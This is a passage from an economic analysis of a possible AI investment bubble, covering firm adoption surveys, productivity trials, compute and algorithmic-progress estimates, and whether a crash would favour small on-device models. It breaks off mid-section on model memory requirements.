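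The wider economy would suffer directly too. BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) cites estimates that AI-related investment added about one percentage point to American growth in 2025. That contribution comes from rising investment, so it would disappear if spending merely stayed level. A fall of a third from Goldman's figure for 2026 would remove spending worth about 0.8% of GDP, though the loss to GDP would be smaller because companies import much of the equipment and build some data centres abroad. Households would also feel poorer. The value of their shares has more than doubled relative to their incomes since 2010, and the BIS thinks this wealth has supported their spending. In a passage quoted in Axios' *The AI boom's historical warning* (2026), the BIS wrote that earlier investment booms of this kind ended in reversals that caused recessions.

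Several things would limit the damage. Many of the losses would fall on companies strong enough to absorb them, like the cloud company in the example, and the largest hyperscalers have older businesses that would keep earning money. American banks report capital near record levels, and total household debt is low relative to GDP compared with recent decades. The ECB considers European banks well placed to absorb shocks. It does not think a correction in AI assets would hurt them much directly, though it expects some losses to reach them through the funds and insurers they deal with. In November Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Federal Reserve, said its staff had begun to model several scenarios for AI, including one in which the technology disappoints.

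Governments and central banks may have less room to help than after earlier crashes. The BIS notes in *Global economic pressure points call for policy discipline* (2026) that near-record public debt and higher interest rates limit what governments could spend in a recession. The Federal Reserve cut interest rates quickly after the dot-com crash, but in November 2026 investors expected central banks to keep raising them.

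## Whether the people and firms using AI gain enough to pay for it

By Cahn's calculation, spending at the present rate would pay off only if customers eventually paid about 16 times what OpenAI and Anthropic now take in. They will do so only if AI is worth more to them than it costs. Supporters of the spending expect gains of that size within a few years. Sceptics expect the gains to be small, to come after today's chips are obsolete, or to stay with customers because competing sellers cut prices. Goswami cites an estimate by the consultancy Bain that the industry needs $2 trillion in annual revenue by 2030. Bain expected it to fall $800 billion short even if companies reinvested all their savings from AI in infrastructure.

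### How many firms use AI

Estimates of the share of firms using AI run from a quarter to nearly nine in ten, mostly because researchers count different firms. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the measures by the US Census Bureau, the payments company Ramp and the consultancy McKinsey. The latest Census figure in the table comes from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, and the survey of executives comes from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026).

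| Who | What counts as use | When | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative sample of US businesses (Census Bureau) | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | September–October 2026 | 24.6% |
| US businesses that pay through Ramp | Paid for an AI product that month | September 2026 | 55.9% |
| Nearly 6,000 firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia (Yotzov and colleagues) | Executive says the firm uses AI | November 2025–January 2026 | 69% |
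| 1,719 respondents in 97 countries (McKinsey) | Regular use in at least one function | May–June 2026 | Nearly 90% |

The Census survey is the best guide to AI use among ordinary American firms, most of which are tiny. Large firms use AI more. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated that recent rates of AI use averaged 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees and 21% to 24% for those with fewer than 50.

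In November 2025 the bureau began asking firms whether they used AI in any business function, rather than only in producing goods or services. The share answering yes jumped from about 10% to about 18%, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026), so a chart that joins the two periods exaggerates the growth. Under the new wording, the share rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, an increase of about two-fifths. The labs' revenue grew far faster, probably because firms that already used AI bought much more of it.

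Firms can buy AI without knowing what they gain from it. According to *Generative AI in Action* (2026), the Chinese retailer Alibaba ran a four-week randomised trial of an AI assistant with 5,940 new customer-service agents in early 2024. The company gave the assistant to all its agents the day after the trial ended, which left little time to study the results.

### Trials of AI at work

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the tool, so differences in skill or enthusiasm are unlikely to explain the result. The largest gains come from short, well-defined tasks. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave writing assignments to 453 professionals. Those with ChatGPT finished in about 40% less time and wrote better. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) cites an experiment in which programmers who built a small web server with an AI assistant were 55.8%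 more productive.

Gains in everyday work are smaller. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed about 5,000 customer-support agents while a software company gradually gave them an AI assistant. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more issues an hour, and beginners gained the most. Kevin Zheyuan Cui and colleagues ran three randomised trials with 4,867 software developers. Developers with a coding assistant completed 26% more tasks, though the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 6% to 46%.

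METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, got the opposite result in early 2025. It recruited 16 experienced open-source developers and had them list 246 tasks on projects they knew well. It then randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster.

That result is now out of date. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, the ten developers who had also been in the first trial took 18% less time, and the 47 newcomers took 4% less. The margins of error for both groups include no effect. But METR thinks the true gain is larger, because some developers refused to join a study that would make them work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who joined held back some tasks they did not want to do without it. METR had also cut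 the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off others.

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) used work records at Microsoft to study engineers who used coding agents, programs that write and run code with little supervision, in the week of 5 January 2026. The study estimated how much these engineers would have done without the agents, based on the work of engineers who never used them. Over nearly four months, the adopters completed 24% more pull requests (changes that a programmer submits to shared code) than estimated, with a margin of error from 14.5% to 33.7%. The gain did not clearly fade over that period.

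The study's weakness is that engineers chose whether to adopt the agents, so those with the most suitable work may have started using them first. Microsoft also sells one of the two agents and employs all three researchers. A completed pull request may be worth a lot or very little.

AI can speed up work more than it raises the work's value. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in the spring. The median answer was that AI made them three times as fast, but the median answers to three questions about value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. The gap can arise when people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as a researcher building in an hour a data display that would have taken days. METR suspects that even the value figures are too high, because developers in its first trial misjudged AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points.

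### What firms see in their accounts

Yotzov and colleagues found that 89% of executives reported no change in sales per employee from AI over the previous three years. The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Even if AI doubled their speed during that time, it would save them 1.5 hours, less than 4% of a 40-hour week, and the firm would benefit only if they used the saved time well.

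The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, though American executives expected 2.25%. A 1.4% gain across the whole world economy, which produces about $120 trillion a year, would be worth at most about $1.7 trillion a year. By Cahn's calculation, customers would have to pay roughly that much each year, so AI companies and their suppliers would have to collect the entire gain. Household use and later gains would add to the total, but executives' forecasts from the winter of 2025–26 do not come close to supporting the spending.

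Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 finance chiefs in the United States for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*. The finance chiefs said AI had raised productivity by an average of 1.8% in 2025. But the changes in revenue and employment that they attributed to AI implied gains of only about 0.8% in finance and other high-skill services, and 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. The researchers think revenue will catch up later. Finance chiefs may also overestimate what AI does for them, as the developers in METR's study did.

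In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), eight in ten respondents said AI had improved their own productivity. Benaich reports that only 37% said it had raised their organisation's operating profit at all. McKinsey's sample leans towards large companies, so smaller firms may do worse.

Few firms have paid for AI by cutting staff. Tabarrok reports that in a Census survey between November 2025 and February 2026, 95.7% of firms said AI had not changed their employment, 2.3% said it had increased employment and 2.0% said it had reduced it. The survey preceded much of the year's growth in coding agents, so the next one may show different results.

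### The claim that 95% of firms saw no return

In *The GenAI Divide* (2025), Aditya Challapally and colleagues at Project NANDA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wrote that 95% of organisations were getting zero return from generative AI. Newspapers and investors widely quoted the figure in August 2025, while technology shares were falling.

The researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences and reviewed more than 300 public AI projects. The other 5% had put a custom or specialised AI tool into regular use, and their users or executives described a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. An organisation would not count if its staff saved time with ChatGPT or its tool brought only a modest profit.

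Critics reject the figure for several reasons. Only about 20% of the organisations had tried a specialised tool, so the 5% that succeeded were a quarter of those that tried. The headline figure also excludes general chatbots, which about 40% had deployed. The sample was only 52 organisations, so 5% is about three, and people who attend conferences are not typical. Challapally and colleagues relied on what people told them and did not examine company accounts. NANDA also develops technology for AI agents, and the report recommended tools of that kind, so NANDA had an interest in finding that existing tools fail.

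The figure also changed meaning as people repeated it. *Toward an AI-Powered Computational Testbed for Workforce Policy* (2026) cites a "95 percent enterprise pilot failure rate", although most organisations in the 95% had never run a pilot of a specialised tool. NANDA made this confusion more likely by writing about organisations in one sentence and pilots in the next.

In the larger surveys, most firms had no measurable gain in productivity by early 2026, and most of McKinsey's respondents saw no effect on profit. This doesn't mean that AI failed at these firms, since they may have gained too little to notice or barely started using it.

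### National output and wages

To estimate the effect on a whole economy, Daron Acemoglu multiplied the share of work that AI changes by the cost it saves there. He assumed that AI could help with about 20% of the work in the American economy, that firms would find it worth using for 23% of that within ten years, and that it would cut the cost of those tasks by 14.4%:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

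That makes 0.66% over ten years, which he treats as an upper limit. He based the cost saving partly on the trials of writers and customer-support agents. The 23% is the most debatable number, because he took it from a study of computer vision. If firms used AI for all the work it could help with, the same calculation would give about 2.9%.

Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs forecast in 2023 that generative AI could add 1.5 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth for ten years, which would raise productivity by about 16% in total. Acemoglu's figure is not strictly comparable because it leaves out gains from giving workers more equipment, but that explains only a small part of the gap. Both forecasts predate agents that can finish a day's programming on their own. Acemoglu's method would give a higher answer today because these agents increase both the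 share of work AI can do and the saving on that work.

Evidence from actual economies is thinner. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a survey of about 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found that chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or hours up to 2024. Users reported saving about 3% of their time. American productivity grew faster in 2024 and 2025, but Baslandze and colleagues think AI's role in that is unclear.

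### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain such weak results with the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm with 100 employees sells $10 million of goods a year. It then has five employees spend a year redesigning its work around AI. Sales fall to $9.5 million with the same number of staff, so measured productivity falls by 5%. The redesign is valuable, but the firm doesn't sell it, so statisticians don't count it as output. The next year all 100 employees do their usual work, and the new methods lift sales to $10.8 million. Productivity is now 8% above its starting level and almost 14% above its low point. On a chart, the dip and the steep rise look like a J.

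The best evidence comes from older technology. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that American productivity at the end of 2017 would be 15.9% higher than official figures showed if the hidden investment that went with computers and software were counted. Wang and Chen cite Paul David's work on the electric motor, which supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899. The big gains came in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt factories to give each machine its own motor instead of driving them all with a single steam engine.

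The objection is that the J-curve can explain away any disappointing result, because a rise in productivity is taken to show that AI works, and a fall or no change is taken to show that the firm is still investing. The theory can be tested if it predicts which firms will become less productive and when they will recover. Kristina McElheran and colleagues found something like the predicted pattern among American manufacturers. Firms that adopted AI became less productive at first, and early adopters later grew faster. But that later growth covers only the firms that survived, and the AI was mostly older software for predicting faults or controlling machines. Most executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues reported no change rather than a dip, which fits slow adoption at least as well as a J-curve.

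Even if AI's productivity gains do follow a J-curve, they may come too late to help today's investors, whose chips will be obsolete within a few years. For the investment to pay off, firms have to reorganise much faster than factories did with electricity. Software teams' rapid adoption of coding agents is the best sign that some firms can, though programmers were already used to changing their tools.

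### Gains to users and revenue to sellers

Companies that sell AI could earn little even if their customers gain a lot. The median firm in the survey by Baslandze and colleagues had revenue of $46 million and planned to spend $35,000 on AI in 2026. A productivity gain of 0.4%, the rate for manufacturing and low-skill services in 2025, would add $184,000 in sales with the same staff. If half of that went to materials and other supplies, the firm would have $92,000 left, or $57,000 after its AI spending.

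If rival sellers halved their prices, the firm would still gain $92,000 but pay only $17,500. The economy would produce as much as before, but sellers would lose half their revenue. If the firm instead had to pay 16 times the original $35,000, in line with Cahn's sum, its bill would be $560,000, about six times its gain. The finance chiefs expected gains to roughly double in 2026, but that would still cover only about a third of the bill.

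Some users appear to value AI far more than they pay for it. The median worker in METR's survey would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. For someone earning $10,000 a month, that is $2,900, while the top subscriptions for individuals cost around $200 a month. METR considers the evidence weak, because the question was hypothetical and answers varied enormously. Employers also receive most of the benefit from their employees' use of AI.

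Sellers can charge close to what a product is worth only if buyers have no good alternative, and AI buyers often have one. Shortly after the period Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied, Microsoft told most of its engineers that it would end their licences for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and move them to its own Copilot. The engineers could keep their productivity gains while Anthropic lost the subscriptions, though Anthropic may still earn something when Copilot runs on its models. Customers can also use AI to avoid paying for other software. In the McKinsey survey, 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided not to buy at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026).

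Lower prices don't necessarily reduce revenue, since customers may use much more, as Anthropic's customers did in the third quarter. A seller's profit then depends on its computing costs, which more efficient chips and models can reduce. But a lab that signed long contracts for today's chips at today's prices would benefit less than a rival that buys later.

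## Whether a funding collapse would stop technical progress

Much of the case for AI spending assumes that models will keep improving, because customers who gain little from today's models might pay far more for better ones. Some critics argue that the bubble is in these expectations, because the technology has nearly stopped improving. This is different from saying that shares are overpriced or that companies are building too much. Even if these critics are wrong, a crash that began with share prices or debt could slow progress by cutting off money for research.

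### The plateau argument

Chatham House, a London foreign-policy institute, published the comment *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* in 2025. It described large language models, the type behind ChatGPT and Claude, as "hitting a performance plateau", with smaller improvements despite rising training costs. If the plateau lasted, investors would no longer believe that AI would keep improving exponentially, which was a basic reason for paying trillion-dollar prices. The comment gave no measurements of the slowdown.

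Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a long-standing critic of large language models, thinks developers will have to give up on them to reach artificial general intelligence, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Could an Alternative AI Save Us From a Bubble?* (2025). He suggests neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with the explicit rules and symbols of older AI programs. He told the RiskReversal podcast in 2026 that pure scaling, or improving models by training ever larger ones, had run its course by about 2024. He attributes the gains since then to code interpreters, which let a model run programs, and to harnesses, the software around a model that steers its work.

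If better software around the models produces the gains, progress can continue, but investors have less reason to pay for ever larger training runs.

### What models have done since

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) reported that the best model of early 2025 scored 8% on its test of reasoning across many disciplines. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% when allowed to use tools. Part of the gain may therefore come from the software around the model, as Marcus argues, but customers benefit either way.

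Models also complete longer tasks without help, often finishing software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. In *AI in 2040*, a podcast discussion from the research group Epoch AI, one speaker said they would not be very surprised if AI solved the Riemann hypothesis within five years. A proof found with AI settled this problem about prime numbers, open since 1859, in November 2026.

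These results rule out a general plateau in 2025 and 2026, but they do not show that AI can do most jobs. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work. According to the summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none met the standard the company sets for employees.

In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) made a narrower case that month. He argued that models remain unreliable and poor at following instructions, and that even if they are improving, they may not improve fast enough to justify trillions of dollars of investment. His examples include companies that rehired people after boasting that AI could replace them. He also suspected that AI-written code had caused a large Microsoft outage, but the Associated Press reported that Microsoft said AI was not to blame.

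This narrower case depends on what customers will pay as well as on what models can do, so the exam scores cannot refute it. Marcus cites a report that Anthropic spent $10 billion developing the Claude 5.5 family. That is slightly less than two months of revenue at the company's third-quarter pace, so the outcome depends on how long each family sells before a rival matches it.

### Where the progress comes from

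The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists computing, algorithms and data as the inputs to better models. Computing for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010, and attributes most of the growth to higher spending and a smaller part to better hardware. A crash would therefore affect computing more directly than algorithms or data.

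Better algorithms and data let developers build equally capable models with less computing. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho guesses that this software progress cuts the computing needed about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. An influential 2024 estimate was threefold. Ho suspects most of the gain comes from better data, on which the big labs spend billions of dollars.

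MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a higher estimate, that the computing needed to match an existing level of ability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. Matching a level of ability is easier than reaching it first, partly because a developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on a broad knowledge test. It attributed 80% to 90% of the best models' performance to computing. Over the period, the computing used to train the top model rose about 5,000-fold, while improvements shared across the industry made training 7.5 times as efficient. Software mattered much more away from the frontier, where the computing that major developers needed to reach a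 modest fixed score fell 50-fold.

Ho guesses that software matters more than computing, while Mertens and colleagues find that computing dominates at the frontier. The findings differ partly because Mertens and colleagues' data end in March 2025. Ho observed in early 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training computing. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* includes an analysis of why OpenAI used less training computing for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. The limited growth in training computing gives Marcus some support on pure scaling, though the models kept improving.

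AI also helps with AI research. Epoch AI found that people working on OpenAI's coding tool Codex added very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. The estimates of software progress may already include some of this help.

### If training computing stopped growing

Researchers combine the two main drivers in a single measure:

effective compute = training computing × software efficiency

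If training compute grows fivefold a year and software efficiency tenfold, effective compute grows 50-fold. If a crash froze training compute but software progress continued unchanged, effective compute would grow tenfold a year, and a thousandfold gain would take three years instead of 21 months. Because the gains multiply, speeds are compared using logarithms, so progress would continue at 59% of its former speed (log 10 / log 50 ≈ 0.59).

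The answer depends heavily on the estimate of software progress:

| Software gain per year | Effective compute growth before | After computing freezes | Speed compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 10× | 2× | 30% |
| 3× | 15× | 3× | 41% |
| 10× | 50× | 10× | 59% |
| 50× | 250× | 50× | 71% |

These figures are probably too optimistic, because software progress may itself need more computing. Some algorithms show their full benefit only in large training runs. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a small run and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. The paper estimates that algorithms that help equally at every scale account for less than 10% of the total gain in efficiency, but this estimate extrapolates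 from small runs to runs about 100,000 times larger.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which AI abilities stagnate once computing power stops growing. It also suggests how progress might continue. Developers may have favoured algorithms that suit large runs because they expected to keep scaling. With fixed computing power, they might look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do.

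Experiments need chips too. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models AI progress using the time horizon, which is the length of software task that AI can complete with 50% success. Length here means how long the task would take a skilled person. METR found that the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and better algorithms come from experiments that use computing. New ideas may also become harder to find, so a fixed stock of chips improves the algorithms ever more slowly. They conclude that:

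growth of time horizon = c × growth of research computing

Here c is a constant, and research computing covers both training and experiments. If growth in research computing halves, growth in the time horizon also halves, and if computing stops growing, progress eventually fades out. As a check, the paper compares models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Ten times as much training computing was associated with tasks about 2.8 times as long, though the paper does not consider evidence from two families decisive.

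More researchers could make up for only a little of the lost computing. When Whitfill and colleagues added staff to the model, halving the growth of computing cut progress by about 45% instead of 50%. By the same arithmetic, if computing stopped growing entirely, progress would continue at about a tenth of its former rate, as long as staff numbers kept rising by 60% a year.

The largest uncertainty is whether AI could replace the researchers. The main model leaves out a runaway loop in which AI improves its own software without needing more chips. Ho thinks such a loop has become less likely but cannot rule it out. Phil Trammell, also writing for Epoch AI, argues that the difficulty of dividing up work and combining the results could hold back even millions of automated researchers.

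### What a crash would take away

Chips that companies have already bought would keep working. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, and that the world's stock had tripled that year. Trained models would also survive, and anyone could still copy the open-weight ones. *Thinking through an AI bubble* points out that the knowledge of how to build such models is now largely public.

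Some existing computing capacity might even become easier for researchers to get. Shane Greenstein, a Harvard economist, told the AI newsletter Transformer in *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?* that a data centre full of AI chips "is not good for much else". Its owner would therefore have to keep renting to AI users, even at low prices. The five best-equipped labs probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, so a lab with money could grow by taking over capacity that others gave up.

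This windfall would not last, because the chips would soon be out of date. *When it all comes crashing down*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, cites Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University, who says that heavy use also wears them out quickly. He doubts that newcomers with three-year-old chips could challenge big companies that can afford new ones.

New clusters are much more exposed, although loans already agreed would protect some of them. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes $34.5 billion of debt that investors agreed to provide for chips that Anthropic will rent. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, about $24 billion of it by summer 2027. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, backs $30 billion of the debt. Lenders with Broadcom's backing accepted 5.75% interest on the largest part, while those without it, who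 are also last in line for repayment, wanted 8.5%. Epoch AI concluded in August, before AI shares fell, that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing growth. A supplier whose own shares have collapsed may be less willing to guarantee the next loan.

Research staff are at risk as well. Chatham House expects squeezed companies to lay off highly skilled employees and raise prices. Labs could also cut their largest training runs quickly, since they can postpone a run much more easily than they can get out of a five-year lease.

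### Who would keep paying

Customers now cover a large part of the cost. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's annual revenue pace rose from $13 billion to more than $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Anthropic is better placed to survive without new investors, because its cash after the share sale would pay its current computing bill, close to $40 billion a year, for about five years. But that bill has been growing fourfold a year, and another year of that growth would use up about three-quarters of the cash unless customers paid more. Anthropic could therefore sustain a large research programme without new investors, but it could not keep expanding at the current rate for long.

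Hyperscalers could also keep funding AI development from the profits of their older businesses if their managers still believed in AI. Transformer notes that Mark Zuckerberg's control of Meta's shares gives him the formal decision, whatever other shareholders want.

Governments might replace some of the lost money. Chatham House expects American labs to seek more defence work after a crash, and *Thinking through an AI bubble* compares government support for AI with the American space programme, which Washington funded for decades despite weak public enthusiasm. But government funding on either model would be much smaller than current AI spending. In summer 2025 the Pentagon gave four AI developers contracts worth up to $200 million each, which together would cover Anthropic's current computing bill for about a week. NASA's spending peaked at about 0.7% of American GDP in the 1960s. The same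 share today would be about $225 billion a year, less than a third of Goldman's figure for AI capital expenditure in 2026.

China is less exposed to a loss of private investment because its AI developers have state money as well as private capital. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Bulletin that Chinese policy concentrates on using AI in factories, logistics and public services. But Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China could probably keep spreading existing AI through its economy, but it would find it much harder to take over the largest training runs.

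### How long the delay might be

The most detailed estimate of a delay is for a slowdown in the growth of computing, not a crash. Whitfill and colleagues compared OpenAI's spending plans as of September 2025, under which that growth slows from about 2028, with a continuation of the earlier trend. They project that under the plans, AI that can complete a month-long software task half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. If it must succeed 80% of the time, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones slip further because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins. If each increase in computing also brings smaller gains than the last, even week-long tasks slip by seven years instead of two.

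A crash could cut computing growth much more sharply, though not to zero. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips rises from 100 units to 300 in a year, as it roughly did in 2025, and spending then halves. Chips deliver about 30% more computing per dollar each year, so half the money would buy about 130 units instead of 260. The stock would still grow by 43%. The time horizons of OpenAI's models grew at nearly the same rate as its computing. If that continued and labs kept the same share of the chips, the time horizon would double about every 23 months instead of every seven months. With unchanged spending, it would double every 13 months.

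These figures cover only the first year. If spending stayed at the lower level, each year's purchases would add a smaller percentage to the growing stock of chips, and old chips would start to go out of use.

Some of this slowdown may happen even without a crash, so a comparison with past trends could exaggerate a crash's effect. Epoch AI expects the biggest labs to take up much of the world's spare capacity within a few years. After that, quadrupling their computing each year would require the industry to more than double its spending every year. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* expects 2-gigawatt training systems in 2028, compared with 5 gigawatts on the earlier trend, and thinks the industry will be about two years behind that trend by 2030 even without a crash.

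Forecasters disagree more about what happens when computing is scarce. Transformer argues that a crash would probably delay artificial general intelligence, but that a rich company with enough conviction could buy computing very cheaply and might even speed up its own research. *Thinking through an AI bubble* describes scenarios ranging from a collapse that lasts for years to a quiet recovery built on open models and existing data centres, but gives no probability for either.

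A funding collapse would probably slow improvement in the best models more than it would slow the fall in the cost of running weaker ones. Mertens and colleagues expect progress at the frontier to slow if computing growth slows, but the 50-fold saving they found below the frontier came from better methods, which developers could keep refining on their existing chips.

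## The case that a crash would favour small, embedded and assistive AI

A crash that slowed work on the largest models might do little harm to products that run on small ones. Some writers argue that these products would even gain, because investors would look for businesses that cover their own costs and engineers for new work. Most of this argument dates from autumn 2025, a year before AI shares fell.

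### Who expects a shift

Cory Doctorow, a novelist and technology critic, was at first pessimistic about what an AI crash would leave behind. *What Kind of Bubble is AI?* (Doctorow, 2023) contrasted the WorldCom fraud, which left usable fibre in the ground, with cryptocurrency, which left almost nothing. According to Loose Wire Blog (2023), he expected AI to leave little too, because its popular products all relied on large models that were expensive to make and run.

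By October 2025 Doctorow was more hopeful. In *The AI that we'll have after AI* (2025), a post on his blog Pluralistic, he expected a crash to leave cheap chips, skilled statisticians looking for work and open-weight models that programmers had barely begun to make efficient. He runs several such models on a laptop with no graphics chip. One of his examples is a button-sized voice assistant for a dishwasher, demonstrated by the hardware developer Pete Warden. It uses the machine's manual to answer spoken questions, runs on a chip that costs a few dollars and needs no internet connection.

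Parts of this argument fit the evidence badly. If, as Doctorow also says, AI chips wear out in two to three years, cheap second-hand ones would not help anyone for long. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from Firefox maker Mozilla, shows the price of the cheapest model at GPT-4's level falling about 60-fold in 45 months. That is evidence against Doctorow's view that the labs neglected efficiency because high costs impressed investors.

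Doctorow gives a more persuasive explanation of why investors overlook modest tools. In a speech he posted on Pluralistic in December 2025, he argued that AI companies can justify their valuations only by replacing highly paid workers, so investors favour huge models over cheap, useful ones. Kilian (2026), in *Cory Doctorow Predicts the AI Bubble Will Burst*, explains Doctorow's term "reverse centaur" for a person who works as a machine's assistant. Assistive AI keeps the person in charge, so it saves less on wages.

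Milton Mueller, who studies internet policy at the Georgia Institute of Technology, objects to "Big AI", the vision of a single dominant system that needs ever more data and computing. Writing for the Internet Governance Project in autumn 2025, he predicted that AI applications would become an ordinary software industry, in which products that meet a specific need succeed and many others fail. He expected a correction to hit chip makers, data centres and model developers hardest, and falling prices to help users. He cites a claim that 95% of organisations got no return from AI, but that figure comes from a weak sample.

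In *What is left if the AI bubble bursts?*, Laurie Smith of the British innovation foundation Nesta lists eight possible legacies, including power supply, datasets, open-weight models, skilled people and the computer systems that organisations repaired so they could use AI. Smith suggests that governments prepare to buy surplus computing cheaply for science and other public purposes. Smith does not predict that investors will turn to small products, but describes many resources that their makers could use.

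*The AI bubble will pop. Intelligence won't* (Stout, 2025) describes an AI system in Austin, Texas, that runs on local computers and helped officials process building permits in days instead of months, but it gives no figures for the system's cost or accuracy. It also cites BloombergGPT, a 2023 model trained on financial data, as proof that specialised models do better in their own field. But BloombergGPT has 50 billion parameters, so it is not a small model, and researchers found later that year that the general-purpose GPT-4 beat it on several financial tasks. Stout would also profit from the shift he predicts, because he runs webAI, which sells models that customers can run on their own equipment.

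Some critics expect what a crash leaves behind to do more harm than good. In *What Happens When the AI Bubble Bursts?* (2025), Leon Furze quotes the sociologist Alex Hanna, who predicts a "thick, sooty grime" over the creative industries. Furze thinks both Hanna and Doctorow are right.

### Money, models and engineers

Suppose an app has 10,000 customers who pay $10 a month, and its staff and other fixed costs come to $70,000 a month. If it also pays a cloud service $4 a month per customer to run its AI model, it loses $10,000 a month and needs investors. If the model runs on the customers' phones instead, the app makes a profit of $30,000 a month and can survive without investors.

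The saving is smaller if the phone version takes more work. In Mozilla's 2026 survey of developers, projects using open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than those using closed ones. Developers cited computing costs, security, maintenance and the difficulty of deployment as obstacles more often than the models' performance. If the phone version needed two more engineers at $15,000 a month each, the app would make no profit, though it would still not need outside money.

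Open-weight models would remain free to use after a crash, but how long they stayed useful would depend on the job. A speech model from 2026 would still transcribe most conversations in 2031, while a model that answers questions about tax law would be out of date within a year or two unless someone supplied it with the new rules. Someone would have to pay to train replacements. Mozilla reports that eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that routes developers' requests to many models, had open weights in August 2026, and that Chinese companies built seven of them. Western developers would therefore depend on those companies continuing to give models away.

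Engineers from the big labs would bring some directly useful skills, since the labs also shrink models to make them cheaper to run. But those who specialise in keeping a training run going across 100,000 chips would have more to learn before they could fit a model into a household appliance.

### Making a model small enough

In distillation, a large model trains a small one. Suppose a sentence begins "The soup is too", and the large model gives "hot" an 80% chance of coming next and "salty" 20%. The small model's error, or loss, is:

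loss = −(sum over words of p × ln q)

Here p is the large model's probability for a word and q is the small model's. If the small model starts by giving each word 50%, its loss is 0.69. A training step changes its parameters slightly. If it then gives "hot" 70%, the loss falls to 0.53. The loss reaches its minimum of 0.50 when the two models agree. The small model learns from the large one's whole set of probabilities, which contain more information than the single word that came next in a real document.

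Sanchit Gandhi and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face distilled OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper into a version with about half the parameters that ran 5.8 times as fast. Its error rate on unfamiliar recordings was within one percentage point of the original's.

Quantisation stores each parameter less precisely. Training usually leaves parameters as 16-bit numbers, and quantisation can convert them to 4-bit numbers, which can take only 16 values. A group of parameters between −0.8 and 0.7 can share a scale of 0.1, so the device stores 0.234 as the whole number 2 and reads it back as 0.2. Each error is small, but together they make the model slightly worse.

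Pruning removes the parts of a model that contribute little. An engineer runs sample text through the model, measures how much each unit in a layer affects the output, deletes the least important quarter and briefly trains the rest to recover some of the lost ability.

In 2023, Google made the first Gemini Nano models for phones by distilling larger Gemini models and quantising the results to 4 bits.

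### The memory sum

The space a model needs is:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter / 8

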